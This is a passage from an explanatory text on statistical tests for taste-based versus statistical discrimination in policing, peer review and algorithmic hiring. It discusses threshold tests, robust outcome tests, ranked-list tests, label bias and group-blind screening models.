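Simoiu and colleagues proposed the *threshold test* to address inframarginality. It uses search rates and success rates to jointly estimate each group's cut-off and the distribution of risk among the group's drivers. They interpret a lower cut-off for one group as taste-based discrimination.

Data on one group at one employer is not enough for this. Suppose 5.7% of B applicants pass and those hired have an average skill of 1.27, as in the running example with a less reliable test and no penalty. Even if the auditor assumes that the employer's estimates are accurate and follow a bell curve, every row of this table would produce those two figures.

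| Average skill of B applicants | Standard deviation of expected skill | Cut-off for B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.47 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.1 |

If the cut-off for A applicants is 1, the employer favours B applicants in the first row, treats everyone alike in the second and penalizes B applicants in the third.

Simoiu and colleagues get more information by comparing many police departments. They assume that drivers' risks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One number sets the average risk and another sets how tightly the risks cluster around it. Each is built from a term for the driver's race and a term for the department:

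log-odds of average risk = race term + department term

log of clustering = race term + department term

The model allows cut-offs to differ by race and department, but uses the same race terms in every department. If Black drivers' risks are more spread out than white drivers' in one department, the model makes them more spread out by the same factor in all departments.

The test needs this restriction because it would otherwise have more unknowns than facts to estimate them from. With four racial groups, each extra department adds eight facts (a search rate and a success rate for each group) and only six unknowns (two department terms and four cut-offs). For 100 departments, there are 800 facts and 606 unknowns, compared with 1,200 unknowns without the restriction. The test also uses prior distributions, which pull the estimates for departments with few stops towards the average.

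With only two groups, however, each extra department adds four facts and four unknowns, so there are always two more unknowns than facts. An auditor who compared only A and B applicants across many employers would therefore have to rely on the priors to tell statistical from taste-based discrimination.

### North Carolina's traffic stops

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

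| Driver's race | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Black and Hispanic drivers faced lower search cut-offs than white drivers in nearly every department. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, so the ordinary outcome test would also have suggested discrimination against Asian drivers. But their estimated cut-off is close to the one for white drivers.

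Police in Raleigh searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. By the outcome test, they were harsher on white drivers, because searches of white drivers succeeded less often. The threshold test instead estimates that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, and white drivers when it was above 9%. Searches of Black drivers could still succeed more often because, by the test's estimates, the share of drivers with a risk above 20% was four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

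Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh. They prefer their own partly because the tests agree about Hispanic drivers and because bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research. Both reasons make their result plausible, but they don't test the inferred distributions. Their third reason is better evidence because it concerns what officers saw. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed unusually often.

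The fitted model reproduced the search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the success rates to within about 3 points. This fit is weak evidence for the cut-offs, because quite different cut-offs can fit the same rates. The ranking of the groups stayed the same under several changes to the analysis. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those that a driver's probation might explain, the cut-offs rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers.

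They also ran the test on days of the week and seasons in place of race, and correctly found little difference in cut-offs. But there is no obvious reason why officers would read drivers less accurately on some days or in some seasons, so this check provides little evidence about Phelps's case. The researchers also could not rule out that officers accept a lower chance of success when they suspect a more serious offence, and suspect such offences more often in Black and Hispanic drivers.

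### Can the threshold test handle unequal signals?

The threshold test allows signal quality to differ by race. When officers can easily tell the guilty from the innocent, their estimates of guilt spread out towards 0 and 1, and the model has a separate term for each race's spread. This is clearest in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017), a later version that replaces the beta distribution. It assumes that the signals from people who carry weapons follow one bell curve and the signals from people who do not follow another, and a number δ measures how far apart the two curves are. A randomly chosen carrier looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-carrier 76% of the time if δ is 1, and 92% of the time if δ is 2. δ therefore plays much the same role as reliability in Phelps's model.

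Pierson and colleagues changed the distribution mainly to speed up the threshold test, which then ran more than 75 times as fast on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City. Speed matters because analysts have to run the test dozens of times to see whether the answer depends on the details. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) also applied the test nationally.

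Goel helped devise the threshold test, but Gaebler and Goel (2025) argue in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify them. The first table in this section shows why. The records are equally consistent with a bonus, equal treatment and a penalty, so any choice among those rows has to come from the model.

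For hiring, the model's doubtful assumption is that the difference between groups is the same everywhere. That would be reasonable if one test were less reliable for B applicants at every employer, but pymetrics trains a separate model for each client, so the difference could vary from job to job. The threshold test could then misclassify a local difference in reliability as a local difference in cut-offs. Like the other outcome tests, it cannot distinguish a penalty from a false belief about group B.

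### Requiring two kinds of evidence to agree

Gaebler and Goel propose a much simpler method, the *robust outcome test*. An auditor infers a double standard against group B only if B applicants pass less often and those hired perform better. If just one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

The test needs no estimates of risk, no details about individuals and no information about who made the decisions. In Raleigh it would be inconclusive, because officers searched Black drivers more often and also found contraband in a larger share of those searches. Based on figures from Simoiu and colleagues, it would find discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 North Carolina departments and against white drivers in one, and would be inconclusive in the other 42.

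Gaebler and Goel prove that the inference is correct under one condition. Write R for expected skill and t for each group's cut-off. Then

if B's pass rate < A's pass rate, and B hires' average performance > A hires' average performance, then t_B > t_A

provided that the two groups' distributions of R have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. To see what this means, put all the applicants in one pool and sort them by expected skill. As expected skill rises, the share of applicants who belong to group A must either never fall or never rise.

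The proof shows that the two findings cannot both occur if B's cut-off is no higher than A's. Under the condition, one group's pass rate is at least as high as the other's at any given cut-off, and its members who pass are at least as good on average.

- If B is the stronger group, B applicants would pass at least as often as A applicants at the same cut-off. A lower cut-off for B could only raise their pass rate, so B cannot pass less often.
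- If A is the stronger group, A hires would perform at least as well as B hires at the same cut-off. A lower cut-off for B could only bring B's average down, so B hires cannot perform better.

One of the two comparisons must therefore indicate the correct direction, although the auditor does not know which. The theorem's general version covers performance measured in amounts, such as sales, and employers whose chance of hiring someone rises gradually with expected skill instead of jumping at a cut-off.

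### When one group is harder to judge

Gaebler and Goel expect the condition to hold when it is about equally difficult to make accurate decisions about both groups. In Phelps's case of unequal tests, it is harder for one group than the other. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* shows that, for bell curves, the condition requires equal variances, so any difference in reliability between two groups with the same variance of skill violates it.

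In the running example, suppose the pool contains equal numbers of A and B applicants. Group A makes up 90% of applicants with an expected skill of −2, 41% at 0 and 90% at 2. The share falls and then rises because the employer's estimates for B applicants cluster in the middle. The next table shows the test's results for this pool. The first row is for comparison and assumes the employer's signal is equally reliable for both groups.

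| Cut-off for A | Reliability for B | Penalty on B | A: pass rate, average skill of hires | B: pass rate, average skill of hires | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.414 | 13.2%, 1.45 | 5.7%, 1.80 | Double standard against B |
| 1 | 0.4 | None | 13.2%, 1.45 | 5.7%, 1.27 | Inconclusive |
| −1 | 0.4 | None | 86.8%, 0.22 | 94.3%, 0.08 | Double standard against A |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 86.8%, 0.22 | 89.7%, 0.13 | Double standard against A |
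| −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 86.8%, 0.22 | 78.5%, 0.24 | Double standard against B |

The first two results are right, and an ordinary outcome test would have got the second wrong. The third is a false alarm, because the employer applies the same cut-off of −1 to everyone. Its screening test is more reliable for A applicants, so it spots and rejects more of the weak ones. A applicants therefore pass less often and perform better once hired, and the audit test counts that pattern as a double standard against them.

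In the fourth row, the employer penalizes B applicants, but the test indicates discrimination against A, as it does for any penalty up to 0.29. The test is inconclusive for penalties from there to about 0.46. Above that, it indicates discrimination against B.

When the groups are equally skilled and neither is penalized, the false alarm occurs at every cut-off below the average. Such cut-offs may well be common in screening, since the pymetrics models recommended more than half of applicants. At cut-offs above the average, the group with the less reliable signal passes less often and performs worse, so the test is inconclusive.

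Gaebler and Goel acknowledge the problem and give their own example, in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The robust test wrongly indicates a double standard against the second group, whose members are easier for the bank to tell apart. The test would also give the wrong result in the second of Simoiu and colleagues' two indistinguishable situations, where blue drivers face the lower cut-off.

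Simoiu and colleagues think such situations are ordinary. Innocent people who expect the police to treat them unfairly may become nervous and evasive, which makes them harder to distinguish from the guilty. Job interviews could work the same way if candidates who expect prejudice are more guarded, whatever their ability.

### How robust is the robust test?

Gaebler and Goel reply that real data come close enough to the condition. They estimated individual risks in four settings: default among applicants to an online lender, reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, weapons found on pedestrians in New York, and passing the bar exam among law students. When they compared Black with white people and Hispanic with white people, one group's share of the pool rose or fell fairly steadily with risk in each case, though never perfectly.

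Next they ran simulations with these estimated risks, applying every combination of cut-offs to the two groups. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it was almost always right about which group was disadvantaged. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured.

This is good evidence that the test can still work despite moderate violations, though none of the four settings is hiring. The evidence is less reassuring about Phelps's case, because the researchers estimated the risks in these checks from recorded data. Interviewers and police officers also use unrecorded impressions, which may be much more informative about one group than the other. Gaebler and Goel call their estimates approximate for this reason, and because they observed repayment only for people who had received loans.

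How much a violation matters also depends on the difference in average skill between the groups. In the running example with a cut-off of −1 and no penalty, the false alarm disappears if B applicants are at least 0.3 less skilled on average. A applicants then both pass more often and perform better, so the test is inconclusive. If the groups are equally skilled, even a small difference in reliability produces a false alarm in a large enough sample. With reliabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.75 for B, the pass rates would be 86.8% for A and 87.6% for B, and the average skill of those hired would be 0.22 for A and 0.20 for B. An auditor would be wise to treat such small gaps as inconclusive.

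But large differences in average skill make real discrimination harder to detect, because the stronger group tends to pass more often and perform better even when the employer penalizes one of the groups. In the simulations, the test was inconclusive most often for the law-school data, where the groups' bar exam pass rates differed most.

Gaebler and Goel also suggest that a failure of the condition might itself be suspicious. Lenders who practised redlining ignored signs that individual Black applicants were creditworthy, which gave the lenders an excuse to refuse them. An auditor should ask why an employer knows less about one group, but Phelps's employer is using the best information it has. In the false alarm above, the test also indicates a double standard against group A, which the employer knows more about, so it would misdirect the auditor.

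### Results from California and from peer review

Gaebler and Goel mainly applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. They found discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research.

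They could not check the condition in the Californian data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone. They rely instead on the rough agreement they found in New York. They also argue that the test is most useful where data are too limited to estimate risk, since better methods exist where data are richer. But in those limited settings, nobody can tell whether one group is harder to judge. The agreement with earlier research helps, but some of that research, including the North Carolina study, also rests on modelling assumptions.

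A null result from the robust test is even harder to interpret. *Bias at the Borderline* applied a version of it to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with the same reviewer scores. If the conference had held these papers to a higher standard, they should have done better afterwards than the others, for example by attracting more citations. The audit ran 27 such tests on accepted and rejected papers, covering institution, country and gender, and found no reliable sign of a higher standard.

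Review at ICLR is supposed to be anonymous, but authors may post their papers online beforehand. The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified this way and 0.2 points among the rest. According to *Bias at the Borderline*, one possible explanation is that decision-makers used an author's institution as a guide to quality. If institution is an accurate guide, outcome tests may not reveal its use. Likewise, a null result from a hiring audit would not rule out statistical discrimination.

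*A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments* (Martin and Marx, 2021) offers a test that works whatever decision-makers have learned about each group. The test would avoid the problem of signals that differ in quality, but it applies to experiments, such as sending employers fictitious résumés, so an auditor with only ordinary hiring records cannot use it.

### Swapping neighbours in a ranked list

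Some screens rank applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, and a ranking contains more information. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, consider an auditor who sees many lists, with the group and later performance of the person at each rank, but not the information used to rank them. They call a ranker unbiased if its objective is to place better performers nearer the top regardless of group, which leads it to sort people by expected performance. A taste-based ranker subtracts a penalty τ from the expected performance of everyone in one group before sorting.

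Suppose that whenever an A applicant is ranked just above a B applicant, the B applicant turns out better on average. The ranker could have improved its lists by swapping the two in all those cases, so it was not sorting by expected performance. Roth and colleagues turn this into a set of inequalities. For every possible pattern of groups down the list,

average performance at a higher rank − average performance at a lower rank ≥ 0

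It is enough to check neighbouring ranks, because the other inequalities follow by addition.

This test works even if the groups differ in skill or in how reliable their signals are, because people with the same expected skill perform equally well on average in both groups. An unprejudiced employer with accurate estimates therefore satisfies the inequalities in every case, including Phelps's, so unequal information alone never causes a violation.

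Roth and colleagues also prove that an auditor with only ranks, groups and performance cannot test anything further. Suppose that when an A applicant is ranked first and a B applicant second, they average five and four sales a day. An unbiased employer could have produced these lists if its information led it to expect five sales from the first applicant and four from the second. The auditor never sees that information, so it cannot rule this out. The same reasoning applies to every other pattern of groups, as long as average performance does not rise further down the list.

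The tradeoff is that the test can miss real penalties. An unbiased employer would be indifferent between two equally promising applicants, but the auditor cannot tell which neighbours in the ranking are equally promising and has to compare them all. The higher-ranked neighbour is usually better, so a penalty smaller than the typical gap between neighbours may not reverse the average difference. If ten applicants' expected performance is spread over a scale from 0 to 1, neighbours differ by about 0.1, which can hide a penalty of 0.05. With 100 applicants, the gap is about 0.01, and the test should detect the same penalty given enough ranked lists.

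When lists are very short, the test can miss even a very large penalty. Suppose each list contains one A applicant and one B applicant, drawn from equally skilled groups, and the employer always ranks the A applicant first. First-ranked and second-ranked applicants then perform equally well on average, which satisfies the inequality.

### LinkedIn's job notifications

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, an algorithm that LinkedIn used to notify members about jobs. It scored members on how likely they were to apply and to receive attention from the recruiter, and notified those above a cut-off. The researchers ranked the 11 highest-scoring members for each of about 193,000 jobs.

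When a woman was ranked just above a man, the man did better on average at all ten ranks the researchers compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. When a man was ranked just above a woman, the man again did better. The algorithm was therefore underrating men relative to women. Unlike most auditors, the researchers could check this against the algorithm's scores, and men had better results than women with the same score. LinkedIn has since retired that version of the algorithm.

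The agreement with the scores is good evidence that the method can detect a real discrepancy, but it does not show that the discrepancy was a penalty in Becker's sense. An algorithm has no animus, although Roth and colleagues note that biased training data can make it behave as if it applied such a penalty.

Scores that ignore differences in reliability could also produce this pattern. In the running example, software that ranked people by their raw test scores would put a B applicant who scored 2.1 above an A applicant who scored 2, though the B applicant's expected skill is 0.84 and the A applicant's is 1.6. The software would therefore seem biased against A near the top of the list. Near the bottom, it would seem biased against B, because it would put an A applicant who scored −2 above a B applicant who scored −2.1, though the B applicant is likely to be better. A fixed penalty would favour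 the same group throughout. An auditor could use this difference to distinguish a fixed penalty from scores that ignore reliability, but only with results from both ends of the list, and InstaJobs produced results only for the people it notified.

Another problem is that the measure of success depended partly on whether a recruiter paid attention to a member's application. If recruiters favoured men, men would have had better results than equally qualified women, and an algorithm that ranked the two equally would have failed the test.

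## What counts as taste when the decision-maker is an algorithm?

An algorithm can't dislike a group, so if group B has to meet a higher standard, the cause must lie in the algorithm's training data or in choices that people made. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the trainer, a procedure that builds a model from past data, from the screener, the finished model that scores applicants. People decide what the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past workers it learns from. Several of these choices can produce the pattern that auditors' tests classify as taste-based discrimination.

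### Ratings that understate one group's performance

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Suppose the label is a supervisor's rating and, as in the earlier example, supervisors rate every B worker 0.414 too low. The hiring test has a reliability of 0.8 for both groups. A model that knows each applicant's group will predict a rating 0.414 lower for a B applicant than for an A applicant with the same test score. If the employer passes everyone with a predicted rating above 1, 13.2% of A applicants and 5.7% of B applicants pass, the same rates as under a penalty of 0.414.

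Roth and colleagues note that a shortfall of any size τ in the training data, a problem known as label bias, acts much like a penalty of τ. The supervisors may be prejudiced even if the people who built and bought the model are not.

The penalty would disappear if the model could not distinguish the groups. With equal numbers of A and B workers in the training data, it would underestimate everyone by 0.207 and pass 8.9% of each group. But other inputs often reveal group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues note that race in the United States is closely correlated with neighbourhood and high school, so a model that isn't given race may still use a proxy for it.

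A label can also favour one group even when nobody has misjudged anyone. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a data-entry firm measures output by hours at work instead of by the amount of data entered. If women work shorter hours because of responsibilities at home, a model trained on hours may rate them lower. Whether the lower rating is an error depends on what the firm needs from its workers.

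### Learning from past hiring

Many hiring models learn from managers' past decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that whether a model inherits any prejudice in those decisions depends on the label it is trained to predict.

Suppose many applicants from groups A and B have the same résumé. After an unrecorded interview, a manager accurately expects each applicant's productivity to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each value is equally common in both groups. The manager hires A applicants at 2 or above but B applicants only at 3 or above. A model given the résumé and the applicant's group could learn three different things from the manager's records.

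| What the model predicts | A applicants | B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only people who were hired | 3 | 3.5 |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 75% | 50% |
| Performance, counting rejected applicants as zero | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The true average is 2.5 in both groups. In the first row, the model favours B because B applicants had to do better in the interview than A applicants to be hired. The model has no record of the interview, so it attributes their good performance on the job to the résumé and the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that the prediction for B never falls, and can rise, as the manager becomes more prejudiced. In the other two rows, the model inherits the manager's prejudice.

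They also simulated all three methods with data on police searches in New York, withholding the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As they made the simulated officers more biased against Black pedestrians, a model trained on the results of searches became more favourable to those pedestrians, while the other two methods became less favourable.

Bias reversal happens only if the manager used information that the model lacks, and the result assumes that performance is measured fairly. If supervisors also underrated B workers, the two errors could partly cancel out. Rambachan and Roth find that the gap between groups can widen or narrow when the model cannot infer group membership.

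An employer who used the first model and passed everyone with a predicted performance above 3.25 would pass every B applicant with this résumé and reject every A applicant with the same one. An auditor might well suspect a preference for B, even though the cause was a manager's prejudice against B.

A firm may also choose between such models purely for profit. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) considers an unprejudiced firm that has to train its algorithm on a prejudiced manager's records. Where discrimination is low enough, the firm earns more with an algorithm that reverses the manager's bias than with one that reproduces it.

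The pymetrics models, which rate applicants by their resemblance to current employees, are closest to the second row. If the client's managers had held B applicants to a higher standard, a pymetrics model could learn to give higher ratings to whatever gameplay was more common among A employees.

### Rules, inputs and language models

Software comes closest to Becker's original idea when someone gives it a separate cut-off for each group or adds a fixed adjustment to one group's scores. An auditor with access to the settings can read such a rule directly. Managers may also override the software's recommendations, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that good records would show every override.

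Prejudice can be harder to recognise in the choice of inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer who collects rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year and for-profit colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. The model then has less information about many Black applicants. The result would look like statistical discrimination in hiring records, even if the employer left out the other rankings on purpose.

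A large language model that rates résumés may never have been trained on data about job performance. Its developers first train it on text, from which it can pick up associations between names and kinds of work. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of a résumé parser that draws conclusions from applicants' names. Developers then usually train the model further on judgements of its answers, and this training may weaken the associations, leave them in place or overcorrect them. If the model marks down all B résumés by a similar amount, it is in effect applying a penalty. If it is worse at telling strong B résumés from weak ones, it acts like an unreliable test. An auditor who can run the model can look for the penalty by changing only the name on a résumé.

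### A screen that cannot see group membership

Many employers try to prevent discrimination by withholding group membership from the algorithm. The algorithm then cannot apply a separate cut-off to B applicants, but it also cannot discount their scores when the test is less reliable for them, as the employer in Phelps's model does.

The running example illustrates the effect. The groups are equally skilled, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If the screen passes everyone whose raw test score is above 1.25, expected skill at the cut-off is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 for an A applicant and 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 for a B applicant. The table also shows two lower cut-offs.

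| Cut-off on the raw score | Pass rate, A and B | Expected skill at the cut-off, A and B | Average skill of those hired, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | 86.8% and 78.5% | −1.0 and −0.5 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| 0 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 0 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 13.2% and 21.5% | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.45 and 0.86 |

At a cut-off of 1.25, an outcome test would suggest favouritism towards B, whether the auditor compared marginal hires or everyone hired. The robust test would also point to a double standard against A, because A applicants pass less often and perform better once hired. Group A's impact ratio would be 0.61. Yet the employer has no preference between the groups, the model contains no penalty or bonus, and everyone needs the same score.

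The tests correctly show that B applicants need less expected skill to pass. An auditor would be wrong only to conclude that somebody wanted this. Hiring records from a single cut-off could not reveal the mistake, because an employer who knew each applicant's group, estimated skill accurately and then added a bonus of 0.5 for B would pass exactly the same people.

The two screens would differ at other cut-offs, as a fixed penalty and unadjusted scores do in a ranked list. For a cut-off c on the raw score, the difference in expected skill between marginal A and B applicants is

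(γ_A − γ_B) × c = 0.4c

At a cutoff of −1.25, the group-blind screen passes the same people as an employer who penalized group B by 0.5. A company that used the same test for selective and unselective jobs could therefore seem biased in opposite directions.

Training the model on accurate performance data does not solve the problem. If the data had equal numbers of A and B workers, the model would predict a skill of about 0.75 for everyone who scores 1.25. That is the average across both groups, so it is too low for A and too high for B. To pass only people with a predicted skill above 1, the raw-score cut-off would have to be about 1.74. Expected skill at that score is 1.39 for A and 0.70 for B, and 6.0% of A applicants and 13.6% of B applicants would pass.

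If the screen could use group membership and had to pass as many people in total as it does at 1.25, its cutoff would be an expected skill of 0.71. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, the pass rates would swap, to 21.5% for A and 13.2% for B. The average skill of those hired would rise only from 1.08 to 1.14, so in this example blindness helps B a great deal while only slightly lowering the average skill of the employer's hires.

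An employer who, like the decision-maker in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, did not know that B's scores were noisier would also pass everyone above the same raw score. Ignorance, blindness and a deliberate bonus can therefore all lead to the same decisions.

Hiding group membership from a model can hurt the group whose outcomes it predicts less well. Kleinberg and colleagues used a national survey of 4,274 white and 469 Black students to simulate college admissions based on predicted grades. They kept the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted when the model ignored race and 19% when it used race. School results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so the model that ignored race rated some strong Black applicants as weak.

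Auditors can make the same mistake in their own estimates. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, include group membership when they estimate risk because leaving it out can distort the results. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. In the running example, an auditor who estimated skill from test scores alone would think that applicants with equal scores were equally skilled and find nothing unusual about the group-blind screen.

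All these calculations assume that the model really is blind to group membership. Rambachan and Roth point out that if its other inputs reveal each applicant's group, a trained model makes the same predictions as one that uses group membership directly.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like taste

A person who misjudges a group can also seem prejudiced. In the bell-curve model, the test score an applicant needs is

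required score = (cut-off + penalty − (1 − γ) × believed group mean) / γ

With a reliability of 0.8, a cut-off of 1 and accurate beliefs, an applicant from group A needs a score of 1.25. A penalty of 0.414 raises the required score for group B to 1.77. A false belief that B's mean is −2.07 has the same effect, as does a penalty of 0.207 combined with a belief that the mean is −1.035. Bohren and colleagues call the set of these combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Employers anywhere on the curve hire the same people, so researchers cannot distinguish between them using performance data. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will attribute the whole difference to taste.

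An employer can also misjudge how reliable the test is. Suppose its reliability for B is 0.8 but the employer thinks it is 0.4. If the cut-off for expected skill is 1, B applicants need a score of 2.5, and only 1.3% pass. Those who just pass have a true expected skill of 2, as if the employer had applied a penalty of 1. With a cut-off of −1, the same mistake would look like a bonus of 1.

Economists have rarely checked whether decision-makers' beliefs are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tried to distinguish taste from statistical discrimination, but only 11 discussed whether beliefs were accurate and only seven tested it. Bohren and colleagues think mistaken beliefs are a reasonable alternative explanation for the findings in nearly all the others.

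An online experiment demonstrated the problem. First, 589 workers in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Then 577 other participants, acting as employers, each saw 20 workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. The profiles gave age, sex and nationality along with details such as a favourite film, but no test results. Employers earned one cent for each correct answer by a worker they hired, minus the wage, so the gaps in wages, performance and beliefs are in comparable units.

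| Gap | Wage offered, in cents | Questions answered correctly | Employers' belief about correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American minus Indian workers | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Americans received lower wage offers than Indians although they did slightly better on the test, where the difference in scores was not statistically significant. An outcome test would suggest taste-based discrimination against Americans. But employers believed that Indians had done considerably better, which more than explains the wage gap. The remaining 0.58 cents suggest, if anything, a slight prejudice against Indians.

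Men received higher offers than women, but the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in performance, so an outcome test would suggest prejudice against men. Accounting for employers' beliefs removes much of this apparent prejudice, because employers underestimated how much better the men had performed.

Bohren and colleagues then told employers the true average for each group and showed them ten more profiles. They reasoned that reliable information should correct an honest mistake but not a belief that serves as an excuse for dislike. The premium for Indian workers halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, because employers had underestimated the difference between their averages.

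The experiment shows that an outcome test can mistake false beliefs for taste. It is weaker evidence of how common this is in real hiring, where employers meet applicants and have more at stake. Bohren and colleagues also did not measure beliefs again after giving participants the information, and some may have changed their offers because they thought the researchers expected it.

A model trained on too few B workers, or on unrepresentative ones, can make the equivalent of an honest mistake. The mistake can persist because an employer or model that rarely selects B applicants gets little new evidence about them. An auditor with enough access could adapt the information test by retraining the model on accurate labels from a representative sample. A model has no motive to ignore such data, so any remaining penalty would probably come from the inputs or from a rule someone had added.

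### When better information widens a gap

In the June 2026 version of their paper on misperception, Escudé and colleagues explain why more accurate screening can fail to reduce the harm from mistaken beliefs, and they include algorithmic screening tools among the reforms to which their argument applies. They divide the effect of better information on a group's average pay into two parts. The first, better matching of workers to tasks, never lowers pay. The second, correcting firms' misperceptions, generally raises pay if firms had underestimated the group and lowers it if they had overestimated it.

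In one example, three quarters of a group are skilled, but firms believe that only a quarter are. One task yields 3/4 from a skilled worker and 1/4 from an unskilled one, and another yields 1 from a skilled worker and 0 from an unskilled one. Firms that know nothing about individuals assign everyone to the first task and pay 3/8. If a perfect test then revealed each worker's skill, average pay would rise by 1/4 even if everyone stayed in the same task, because firms would find more skilled workers than they expected. Moving the skilled workers to the second task would add another 3/16.

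If the truth and the belief are swapped, average pay falls from 3/4 to 7/16, because the loss from the corrected belief exceeds the gain from better matching. When firms overestimate both groups, a group can therefore earn less than an equally skilled one even if firms think more highly of it and have better information about it.

Escudé and colleagues also ask whether giving firms better information about both groups narrows the gap between them. It does if the information becomes nearly perfect, but smaller improvements can widen the gap. Suppose half of each group is skilled, but firms believe that three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B are. An easy task yields 1 from a skilled worker and nothing from an unskilled one, while a demanding task yields 4 from a skilled worker and loses 4 on an unskilled one. A workers earn 1.49 more on average when firms use a test that is right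 69% of the time, and 1.58 more when it is right 80% of the time. Over that range, firms give the demanding task only to high-scoring A workers, who therefore gain most from a more accurate test. A perfect test eliminates the gap.

The same can happen with pass rates. Suppose an employer with a cut-off of 1 believes B's mean is −2.07 when it is really 0.

| Reliability for both groups | A passes | B passes | Gap in percentage points |
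|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 0.02% | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 13.2% | 5.7% | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 14.6% | 10.2% | 4.4 |

The gap grows between the first two rows, although B's impact ratio rises from almost zero to 0.43. An auditor could report that a new screening tool had made things better or worse, depending on the measure.

### Is "taste" still a useful category?

*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) applies the economists' distinction to algorithms and notes that training data encode the choices of designers and other decision-makers. On this view, an algorithm discriminates by taste if its objective or its labels penalize a group, whatever anyone intended. The distinction helps predict how better information would change a gap between groups. A perfect test for both groups would eliminate a gap caused only by unequal reliability. But if ratings understated B's performance by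 0.414, a model trained on them would pass 15.9% of A applicants and 7.9% of B applicants even with a perfect test.

Kleinberg and colleagues prefer to ask which human choice caused the disparity. They divide it into parts due to the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of inputs and the training procedure, and attribute the remainder to real differences in productivity, which they call structural disadvantage. An auditor with the data and code could check some of these parts directly, for example by retraining the model to see whether the firm could have built a more accurate one. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* describes a related scheme by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, which separates errors in records, intentional bias, statistical bias and structural bias. Kim uses "statistical bias" to mean bias from unrepresentative data, not statistical discrimination in Phelps's sense.

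The second approach explains algorithms better because inputs and design choices easily describe two cases that the economists' categories don't separate well. The group-blind screen fits neither category well. It applies no penalty, but it also doesn't make the best use of the available information, which an employer who discriminates statistically would do. The employer who deliberately collects poor information about Black applicants' colleges fits both categories.

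But the second approach is much harder for the auditor to use. Measuring the remainder requires knowing applicants' true productivity, which nobody observes for those who were rejected. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the other parts can be checked only if firms have to keep their training data and let others examine it. The result also depends on how the auditor measures the gap. In the running example, both groups have the same average test score, so an auditor who divided up the gap in average scores would find nothing to explain, even though 13.2% of A applicants and 21.5% of B applicants pass.

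An auditor who has only hiring records can therefore identify only the economists' patterns, and should describe them as patterns. With good performance data, the auditor might find that B applicants needed 0.4 more expected skill to pass. To call that taste, the auditor would also need to know who chose the labels, inputs and cut-offs, and why.

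## What can tests run on the screening model itself add?

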